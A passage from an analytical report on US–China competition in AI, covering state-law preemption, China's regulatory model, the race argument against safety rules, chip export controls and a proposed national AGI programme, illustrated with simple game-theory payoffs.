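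Besides helping developers directly, the administration has tried to stop US states from regulating them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trump then used an executive order in December to tell the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and to make states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict.

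None of these measures is a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the FTC can override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). But pressure may lead states to change their laws even if the legal argument for overriding them is weak. Colorado replaced its AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. EPIC complains that the new version drops many of the safety and testing requirements.

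The politics of AI in the United States had shifted by the end of 2026. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have stopped states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Two weeks after the election, one of its two sponsors proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Governors of both parties also asked Congress to preserve the states' authority to protect consumers, workers and children (PYMNTS, *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*).

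Trump maintained his position abroad, telling leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation group (APEC) in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. At the meeting, Xi Jinping called for the United States and China to coordinate on AI safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

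### What Beijing offers, and what it demands

China's most comprehensive national AI strategy is the "AI Plus" initiative, which aims to spread AI applications through the country's industries. According to Transformer, its most urgent purposes are to boost the economy and cope with an ageing population.

Sitaraman and Parek call the Chinese approach "state-corporate fusion". The state takes part in the market through investment funds and state-owned companies, and supports them with subsidies and favourable rules. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the state-owned Bank of China's announcement that it would invest one trillion yuan, or about $140 billion. Under its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme, the government is building data centres in the sparsely populated west to process data from the crowded east. Some cities also give companies vouchers towards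 the cost of computing time.

China also imposes binding rules on the companies it supports. Since August 2023, its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer the public a service that could influence opinion. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. But the 2023 measures exempt research and internal use, so they would not cover a laboratory accident like OpenAI's in July 2026.

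The Chinese government therefore both supports AI companies and enforces rules on them, although those rules have more to do with controlling information than with preventing a catastrophe. It may also be better able than the US government to hold its companies to a pace of development agreed with another country, because it already helps fund and manage them. The US government would need new legislation, or companies willing to keep an unenforceable promise like the White House Accord.

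### How a foreign rival weakens regulation at home

In 2018, when American senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's handling of personal data, he warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make the United States fall behind Chinese competitors. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, opponents of regulation later used the race with China as one of their main arguments against a federal data protection law, a 2022 package of antitrust reforms, and a broad AI accountability bill.

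Companies have also used competition with China as an argument against safety rules. In 2024 California considered a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to test powerful models before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The following year, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the Action Plan and used the rivalry to justify every policy it proposed, including looser copyright rules for training data. Politicians of both parties have adopted the argument too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) records that at a Senate hearing in May 2025, a leading Republican and a leading Democrat both spoke of beating China, and OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

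These examples show that companies use the argument, but not how often it succeeds. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, for instance, but his main public objection was that the bill covered only the largest models. The argument can also hurt the industry. AI Now points out that it helped justify restrictions on chip exports, which closed a large market to Nvidia.

The argument can persuade even a government that wants safe AI. Suppose the two companies in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 8, 0, 9 and 3, are in different countries, and each government can make its own company careful by regulating it. A government that cares only about its own company's earnings then faces the same dilemma as the company. Now suppose a government also values protecting its own public from that company's mistakes, which adds s to its payoff whenever it regulates.

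| Value of protecting the public (s) | Both regulate | Only this government regulates | Only the rival regulates | Neither regulates | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 9 | 3 | none, it never regulates |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 0, it always regulates |

When s is between 1 and 3, the threshold is (3 − s)/2. A government in the second row will regulate if it thinks there is at least an even chance that the other will too. A company that wants to avoid regulation can try to convince its government that the foreign government will never regulate, or that the company's products are not very dangerous. If the government believes either claim, it will not act as the outside enforcer, and the companies in both countries will still face their original collective action problem.

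In 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software, alarmed officials and bankers, and the White House prepared an order asking developers to let the government examine advanced models before release. *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026) reports that one draft allowed up to 90 days for this, while some companies preferred about 14. On 21 May, hours before the ceremony, Trump postponed the signing. He said that America was leading China and that he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*). The news site Semafor reported that Musk, Zuckerberg and former White House adviser David Sacks had pushed for the delay, although Reuters could not get a comment from their companies (*Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete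 with China*).

By 2 June Trump had signed a version of the executive order that gave the government up to 30 days to review frontier models (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). The scheme is voluntary, and officials cannot approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Rivalry with China did not prevent the order, but it probably helped to keep it weak. The earlier draft was also voluntary, so officials had given up on mandatory review before the president objected.

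### The reply that the rivalry is real

The argument that the United States and China are in an AI race may be true even if companies profit from it. In *The Great AI Game*, a study for the Austrian defence ministry, Späth (2026) argues that most countries are wrong to see AI as a race, but he makes an exception for these two. He calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for them because the best models, computing power and talent will help decide which of them dominates the world. Chatham House, a London think tank, describes AGI or superintelligence as the main prize in their competition. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* adds that the two countries are already provoking each other, as tighter American technology controls lead China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan.

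Even if the rivalry is real, it is not a reason to oppose every rule. A rule can erode a country's lead only if it slows the work the lead depends on. A pre-release review delays sales, but the company can keep training its next model and using the finished one internally. Rules on privacy or audits may not slow that work much either. A compulsory pause in training would slow it, so a government that expects its rival to keep training has good reason to worry about one.

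Späth's own evidence also makes a lasting victory seem less likely. He observes that freely available models have repeatedly caught up with the leading ones within months. If that continues, the United States could lose much of its lead through a small delay, but a lead that short would also be less valuable.

### Are the two governments after the same prize?

The case for holding back safety rules is strongest if China is racing for superintelligence and the first country to build it will permanently dominate the others. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). A passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* similarly argues that the real race to AGI is mostly among American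 companies.

Transformer gives several pieces of evidence about Chinese aims:

- The AI Plus plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence.
- The five-year plan published in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI.
- The government has not tried to concentrate the country's computing power, which a serious state effort to build AGI would need.
- China's main economic planning agency compares AI to the steam engine and electricity, which many countries can use at once.
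- Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese developers that say they want AGI, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded early nuclear weapons. But it also mentions an October 2025 news report that people in China were beginning to talk about superintelligence.

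Some of this evidence comes from the same people, since the Transformer article draws on a research paper about the race narrative that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh. Public plans also contain little information about secret projects. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a report that Beijing had told leading AI specialists to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons, which suggests that Beijing does not see AI only as a tool for its factories.

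Chinese priorities may reflect limited resources as much as a lack of interest. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power and AGI would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital than their American rivals. Their aims could change within a few years if they get more of both.

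American officials disagree about what winning the AI race would mean. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, has called the idea that AGI is imminent "a distraction". David Sacks has said that winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack", which would make the race a competition for customers. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares the economic version of the race to securing oil supplies and the military version to building nuclear weapons. A country that comes second in selling AI still earns a good deal, so the winner's advantage is smaller. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a smaller advantage makes a pause easier.

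A government that mainly wants growth, not superintelligence, may still neglect safety by letting companies rush chatbots and factory robots to market. But the Chinese plans suggest that Beijing would give up less by agreeing to limits on the most advanced models, as long as those limits exempted ordinary applications.

### What a mistaken belief in a race does to trust

A government can misjudge how likely its rival is to cooperate, which affects p, or how much the winner gains, which affects the trust threshold.

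In the stag hunt introduced at the beginning, the payoffs are 8, 0, 6 and 3 and the threshold for cooperating is a probability of 0.6. Suppose China would cooperate with a probability of 0.8, but the United States has heard so much about a race that it estimates 0.4. At the true probability, cooperating is worth 6.4 to the United States and defecting 5.4. At its own estimate, cooperating is worth 3.2 and defecting 4.2, so it defects. China then sees that the United States really is racing and has less reason to hold back. If China also defects, each side gets 3, and the American estimate looks correct even though it was wrong when the race began.

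Now suppose Washington also believes that the loser will fall under the winner's permanent control. If this lowers its payoff for cooperating alone from 0 to −7, the threshold for cooperation rises to 0.83, and Washington would still race even after correcting its estimate of the chance that China will cooperate to 0.8. If it also thinks winning alone is worth 9 instead of 6, it would race however much it trusted China.

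Officials may still feel safer assuming that a race is on. With the higher exposure, a government loses 10 by wrongly trusting its rival (−7 instead of 3), but only 2 at first by wrongly distrusting it (6 instead of 8). The loss from distrust grows to 5 once the rival responds by racing too, but officials can easily overlook this because the rival's response seems to confirm their suspicion.

There is some anecdotal evidence that American talk of an AI race weakens advocates of AI safety in China. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the New America think tank, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when America's AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant remarked that the plan's opening line about a race for dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that even if China is not racing now, it may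 feel compelled to if the race narrative takes hold.

### Governments that regulate anyway

Foreign competition does not always prevent governments from regulating AI. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Illinois has a law on AI audits, an area in which the FRONTIER Act would have barred new state requirements. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law although the technology industry's trade association had asked him to veto it. China kept its rules on AI services while trying to catch up with American companies.

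In the table above, these governments have a high s or little to lose abroad. The Chinese Communist Party has its own reasons to control what chatbots tell people, whatever other countries do. An American state that worries about fraud or harm to children keeps most of the benefit of its own rule, and developers are unlikely to leave its market. The European Union has few leading AI developers, so it has less to lose if foreign companies move faster.

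European governments with promising AI companies of their own have behaved more like the US government. France and Germany lobbied to weaken the AI Act's requirements for foundation models, the large models on which other products rely, because they worried about competitiveness. Chatham House, which describes their lobbying, sees the EU as a whole moving from safety towards competitiveness. It also notes that the EU set aside only €1 billion to implement and enforce the act, while the largest cloud companies were expected to invest $527 billion in 2026 alone.

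The EU's AI Act also applies to American and Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe. Because leaving the European market would be expensive, the European Commission can enforce rules on these companies even when their own governments decline to do so. The Commission lacks this leverage over foreign governments, which may have no product to sell in Europe, and the act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

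## Chip export controls

Chinese AI developers rely heavily on chips that American companies design, which gives the United States leverage over them that does not depend on access to its market. Since October 2022, it has restricted sales of the most advanced of these chips to China. Export controls improve one side's position by slowing the other side down. The two-by-two game leaves out this kind of move, because its players can only maintain or cut their own safety efforts.

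Companies have few legal ways to cut off each other's supply of chips. OpenAI can refuse to sell its models to a competitor, but it can't forbid Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, from selling to that competitor. If it organised a boycott of Nvidia with other large customers, it would risk an antitrust case. A government can make such a sale a crime, and the US government claims that power even over some sales between foreign companies.

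### Why chips are easier to control than software

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first rules on 7 October 2022. Exporters needed a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips, computers that contained them, and many of the machines that make advanced chips. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), the aim was to keep China from using such technology to modernise its armed forces. A few weeks earlier, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had set the broader goal of keeping "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

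AI chips are easier to control than research papers or programs, which anyone can copy in seconds, because only a few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that the most advanced factories use. All three rely on American technology, which is the legal basis for American rules on goods made abroad. Shipments are also bulky. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, used to play down smuggling by pointing out that one of the company's systems weighed nearly 1.8 tonnes.

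The long supply chain gives governments many places to stop production, but also lets smugglers divert chips at many points after they leave the factory. Huang admitted to a Senate committee in December 2026 that people had smuggled computers with Nvidia chips into China, somewhere among "our customers' customers' customer", as The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports.

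Companies soon found legal ways around the rules too. Nvidia designed chips for China that fell just below the limits, so in October 2023 BIS changed the technical test, covered weaker chips and required licences for exports to 43 countries. Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad. In ChinaTalk's January 2025 podcast *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel named TikTok's owner, ByteDance, as a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services. He also said that Malaysia had been adding, over a few years, as much data centre capacity as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

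The Biden administration responded that month with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and did not replace it for 18 months.

### The H200 and the rule of November 2026

In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a powerful chip but no longer Nvidia's best, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. A January 2026 rule required officials to consider each application on its merits instead of refusing by default. According to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), companies sought permission to ship 3.4 million H200s and similar AMD chips from December to May, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD accounted for 272,000 of these, or 31%, although the Pentagon lists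 all four as linked to the Chinese military.

Few of the chips seem to have arrived. None had by May, and in July a Commerce official told Congress that deliveries had begun but were very small, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Nvidia later said it had stopped shipping H200s to China. Beijing may have been part of the reason, since Reuters reported in January that Chinese customs officers had orders not to let the H200 in.

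On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, BIS released a rule against renting chips in third countries. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is about what 750 H100s provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and far less than developers use to train a leading model. The limit also applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under American arms embargoes. Data centres that already exceed it have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

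The rule also requires licences for most shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report shipments monthly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, which has a separate exemption for approved companies. Google can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor, so a measure against China also helps American cloud companies.

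China's commerce ministry accused the United States of interfering in trade between Chinese companies and other countries. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, but also asked for consultations, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

A week later, on 23 November, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls again by blacklisting Megaspeed. It had been investigating the Singapore cloud company since 2024 over the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal* lists six related companies added at the same time, including an Alibaba subsidiary. Megaspeed and Alibaba deny diverting chips.

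By early December neither government had announced a reversal. Two bipartisan bills, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, would add controls. But Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, in two or three years, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

### Whether a lead buys safety

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argued that denying chips to authoritarian states gives democracies a buffer of time, which they can use to build powerful AI more carefully. For example, a developer with a seven-month lead could test for three more months and still finish first. This agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader with a larger lead chooses more safety.

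The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the gap could widen through 2027 because of reduced access to Nvidia chips and limits on distillation (training a model on another model's outputs).

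It is harder to tell how much of the gap is due to the controls, because American companies also have more capital. The founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. Tao, writing in a Chinese state newspaper that has little reason to exaggerate the effect, also acknowledges that the restrictions make the most advanced models harder to train.

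There is much less evidence that the United States uses its lead for safety. A leading American company's closest rival is usually another American company. Chip controls widen OpenAI's lead over DeepSeek but not over Anthropic, so OpenAI has nearly as much reason to hurry as before. The country could use its lead for safety only if the government held all American companies to a slower pace or the companies agreed on one themselves.

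The government has shown little interest in doing so. When Trump postponed his order on reviewing advanced models, he treated America's lead as something to protect rather than as time to use. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, took a similar view when he opened Huang's hearing, saying that "losing this race is not an option" and speaking of preserving American dominance for generations (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). A government with that aim may never consider its lead large enough to give up any of it.

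### What controls do to the country behind

Critics predict that the controls will make China more hostile, less trusting and eventually independent of American chips. More hostility could cancel out the safety benefit of a larger lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, how much safety the leader chooses depends on its lead divided by the follower's enmity. If controls lengthened the lead by half but doubled China's enmity, the leader would choose a quarter less safety.

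Both predictions can be right, because the controls affect the two countries' payoffs differently. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 8, 0, 6 and 3, both sides have a trust threshold of 0.6. If the controls raise the United States' payoff for cooperating alone from 0 to 2, because China can't race ahead as fast, the American threshold falls to 0.33. For China, cooperating alone becomes more dangerous because it is already behind. If its payoff for doing so falls from 0 to −3, its threshold rises to 0.75. If China put the chance of American cooperation at 70%, it would have cooperated before the controls but not after them.

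China has protested against the controls but kept talking to the United States about AI. Its foreign ministry called the November rule "economic coercion", and both it and the commerce ministry said the rule went against what Trump and Xi had agreed. But Beijing would protest even if it were not angry, because it wants the controls lifted. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that on 20 October the commerce ministry condemned an American order barring federal civilian agencies from using Chinese AI, and in the same statement urged the United States to make good use of the two countries' AI dialogue. On the day the November rule took effect, the two presidents promised more cooperation on AI. The controls may still have made China less willing to accept an agreement that leaves it behind.

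China's own production is growing from a low base. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. His department later approved 879,000 foreign chips in six months, more than four times as many. Huawei has probably increased its output since then. Chinese analysts in Tao's article expect demand for cheap AI services to speed up the move to domestic chips.

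The controls are not the only reason China is moving toward making its own chips. If Beijing did keep out the H200 when Washington was willing to sell it, then it wants its own supply even when it can buy abroad. The original controls gave it good reason to, but lifting them now might do little to change its plans. Unlike restrictions on chips, restrictions on chipmaking machines also slow the factories that would replace the imports. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would tighten the restrictions on machines.

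Smuggling makes the trade-off worse for the United States. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion in technology to China, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. Every smuggled chip reduces the American lead, but the controls offend China as much as if none got through. Better enforcement could therefore widen the lead with little added diplomatic friction, at least where it stops sales that were already illegal. The November rule went further by restricting rentals that had been legal.

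### Who gains from the controls at home

Export controls divide the American AI industry. Nvidia loses sales when it can't export to China. In written testimony, Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposes Chinese diversion of chips but argues that America is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). On this view, a Chinese developer that depends on Nvidia is better for the United States than one that depends on Huawei. The argument has some force, since a country can threaten to cut off only what it supplies, but it also serves Nvidia's commercial interests.

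Companies that build AI models have the opposite interest, because chip controls weaken their Chinese competitors. In January 2026 Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, although Nvidia had invested in his company, Anthropic. Trump called Elon Musk from a White House meeting on the controls in November, and Musk supported tougher ones, according to Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick stalled Trump's Nvidia chip crackdown on China despite repeated orders*. Musk owns an AI developer that competes with Chinese laboratories. He and Amodei may be right about security, but a government that relies on their advice is relying on people whose companies would gain from the policy.

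The government has a financial interest in approving exports because it takes a 25% share of the sales. Huang also told senators he had donated $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed blacklisted for months, but that the Commerce Department "has the pen" (The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026)). Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, August and November 2026, according to sources quoted by Axios. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stalled each time and warned that tighter limits could start a trade war. His department denied that Bessent had confronted him and did not immediately comment on the rest of the report.

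According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS said the November rule was written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council. This is close to Allison's account of policy as the result of bargaining among officials.

Such divisions make it difficult for Beijing to interpret changes in the controls. It might mistake months of delay for goodwill when the cause was one reluctant department, or a sudden crackdown for a change of strategy when the cause was a scandal. Officials in Beijing seem to understand this. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that they attribute the latest restrictions to splits within the administration and therefore want to stay on good terms with the president. But if American policy depends on who is winning an argument in Washington,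 China has less reason to trust any promise to relax the controls.

### Trading the controls away, or using them to enforce a deal

The United States has already used export rules as leverage, though in trade negotiations. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. After talks with China, it suspended the rule for a year (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). China also suspended limits on exports of minerals that American industry needs.

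A similar exchange could support an agreement on AI safety. In the example above, the controls raised China's trust threshold to 0.75. Suppose Washington promises to relax them for as long as China keeps to an agreement, and that this raises China's payoff from joint cooperation by 4, to 12, and lowers the United States' by 1, to 7. Both then have a threshold of 0.5. If relaxing the controls lowered the United States' payoff by more than 2, however, it would do better to race even if it were certain that China would cooperate. The bargain therefore works only if Washington does not consider the chips too dangerous to sell. Scott has said that if advanced chips are reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut", which leaves little room for such an offer.

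Controls might also be used to punish breaches of an agreement. The United States already polices other countries this way, and acts much like an outside enforcer towards data centres in Malaysia. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that BIS may respond to governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or blacklistings. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use.

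The United States can't be the outside enforcer of an agreement with China, because it would be one of the parties. If the United States broke the agreement, nobody could cut off its chips. China could retaliate by withholding minerals such as gallium, germanium and antimony, so each side would have some means of punishing the other, as in a repeated game. But chips that have already arrived keep working for years, so stopping new deliveries would punish a violation slowly.

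Washington could respond more quickly if Chinese developers rented computing power, because a cloud company can end a customer's access at once. An agreement might let Chinese developers rent more chips as long as they kept to its terms. The November rule leaves some room for this because BIS considers licence applications case by case, but the rule's purpose is to stop such rentals. China would also have to accept that Washington could cut off Chinese companies' access in an unrelated dispute.

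The leverage that chip export controls give the United States will probably not last. Washington can bargain by offering China more chips or threatening to allow it fewer because China can't yet make enough good ones itself. Each new restriction gives China another reason to build factories, and once those factories can meet its needs, Washington will have much less to bargain with.

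## A national programme to build advanced AI

Export controls slow a rival's developers. A government could also build advanced AI itself instead of relying on private companies to stay ahead. People who propose this usually model it on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs.

### The Manhattan Project as a race

Chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms can be split. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that this might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Many of the physicists who had fled Europe wanted the United States to build a bomb because Germany might build one. The US Army took charge of the work in 1942.

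By then the German army had already concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and had handed most of the research to a civilian council. The Americans did not know this, so they spent more than two years racing a rival that had largely dropped out.

In November 1944, an Allied intelligence unit called Alsos searched papers that a leading German physicist had left in Strasbourg. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and would not have one soon. Work at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's bomb laboratory, continued as before. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left when he heard the news, but hardly anyone else did. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled that some colleagues stayed out of scientific curiosity, some because the bomb might save American lives in the war against Japan, and some because they feared for their careers.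 He also recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

The money already spent gave officials another reason to finish the Manhattan Project. James Byrnes, who coordinated the American war economy, warned Roosevelt in March 1945 that the project had cost almost $2 billion and would face relentless investigation if it failed.

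In a stag hunt, a player that learns its rival is not racing should stop too. The United States carried on because the bomb now had other uses, so American leaders preferred being the only country with one to nobody having one, which is the payoff order of a prisoner's dilemma. The case is a poor guide to how governments would act in peacetime, since the United States was at war with Germany and could not have made an agreement with it. But people who start a national programme out of fear may find new reasons to continue once the fear has gone.

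### The proposals of 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called for a similar effort in June 2024 in a series of essays titled *Situational Awareness*. He argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that "no startup can handle superintelligence". He predicted in a summary published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and that the final stage would take place in a secure government facility. He founded an investment firm focused on AGI, so he profits if investors share his expectations.

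On 19 November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. MeriTalk reports that this was the first of 32 recommendations and that the commission wanted the Pentagon to give the project priority. According to *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, the commission wanted Congress to let the government sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It did not propose a new government laboratory like Los Alamos. *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI* adds that the report stressed partnerships with business but gave no specific investment plan.

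A national programme would probably add government power more than money. Companies lack a government's power to merge rivals, classify research and protect it with intelligence agencies, but they already spend on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* cites Aschenbrenner's figure that the project cost 0.4% of American GDP at its peak, which would be about $100 billion a year today. Investors had pledged roughly that much per year to Stargate, a private data centre venture that OpenAI helps to lead. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* puts the Manhattan Project's total cost at only about $30 billion in today's money.

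The government has mostly not used that power. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) compares the essays with events up to 21 May 2026 and finds that many of the technical forecasts were holding up, while most of the political proposals had made no progress. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not voted trillions of dollars, and democratic countries had not formed a coordinated coalition. Dubach calls this verdict provisional because some of the deadlines run to 2028 or later.

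### What the Genesis Mission is

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched on 24 November 2025, is the closest the US government has come to starting a national programme to build advanced AI. The White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025) says the country is in "a race for global technology dominance" in AI. Hendrix (2025) reports in *Trump Executive Order Launches AI 'Genesis Mission'* that the administration called the mission "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

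The Genesis Mission's purpose is much narrower than that comparison suggests. The Department of Energy is to build a platform that uses the government's scientific data to train models for research and create AI agents that test hypotheses (COSSA, *Trump Administration launches AI-focused 'Genesis Mission'*). The aim is to double the productivity of American science within ten years (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). Darío Gil, who leads the mission, complained that people focus too much on the AI. He described the mission as "AI for something — for science, for engineering" (FedScoop, *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*).

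The department also relies on the companies that a Manhattan Project for AI would replace or absorb. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) lists Microsoft, Google, AMD, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia as partners. These companies still compete with each other, and the mission gives the department no authority over how carefully they develop their models. In some parts of the programme, the state develops AI itself. Jamison (2026) notes in *The Genesis Mission* that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, is working on classified AI.

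A year after the Genesis Mission launched, about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to it, and companies had pledged $2.5 billion, partly in computing time and access to models (FedScoop, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). Together, these commitments come to less than 2% of what the largest cloud companies were expected to invest in 2026. The Department of Energy counted 297 projects in the first year (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). The October awards included $159 million for second-phase projects (Graham, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, 2026).

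Congress has been less enthusiastic than the White House. Both chambers rejected a $1.2 billion request for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would cap spending on the mission at about $468 million across three offices. Gil told FedScoop that a lack of money was limiting the mission's impact. He also denied reports that his office was diverting other research funds to the mission.

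Judged by its budget and purpose, the Genesis Mission is mainly a science programme in which the state supports private developers and buys from them. But a foreign government that takes the official comparison literally could think that the United States has begun a national race. The department often calls its subject "Super Intelligence", which makes that mistake easier to make.

### One project instead of several

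A real national project would replace several competing companies with one developer. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, examines what would change. It calls a programme centralised if only one project does pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model.

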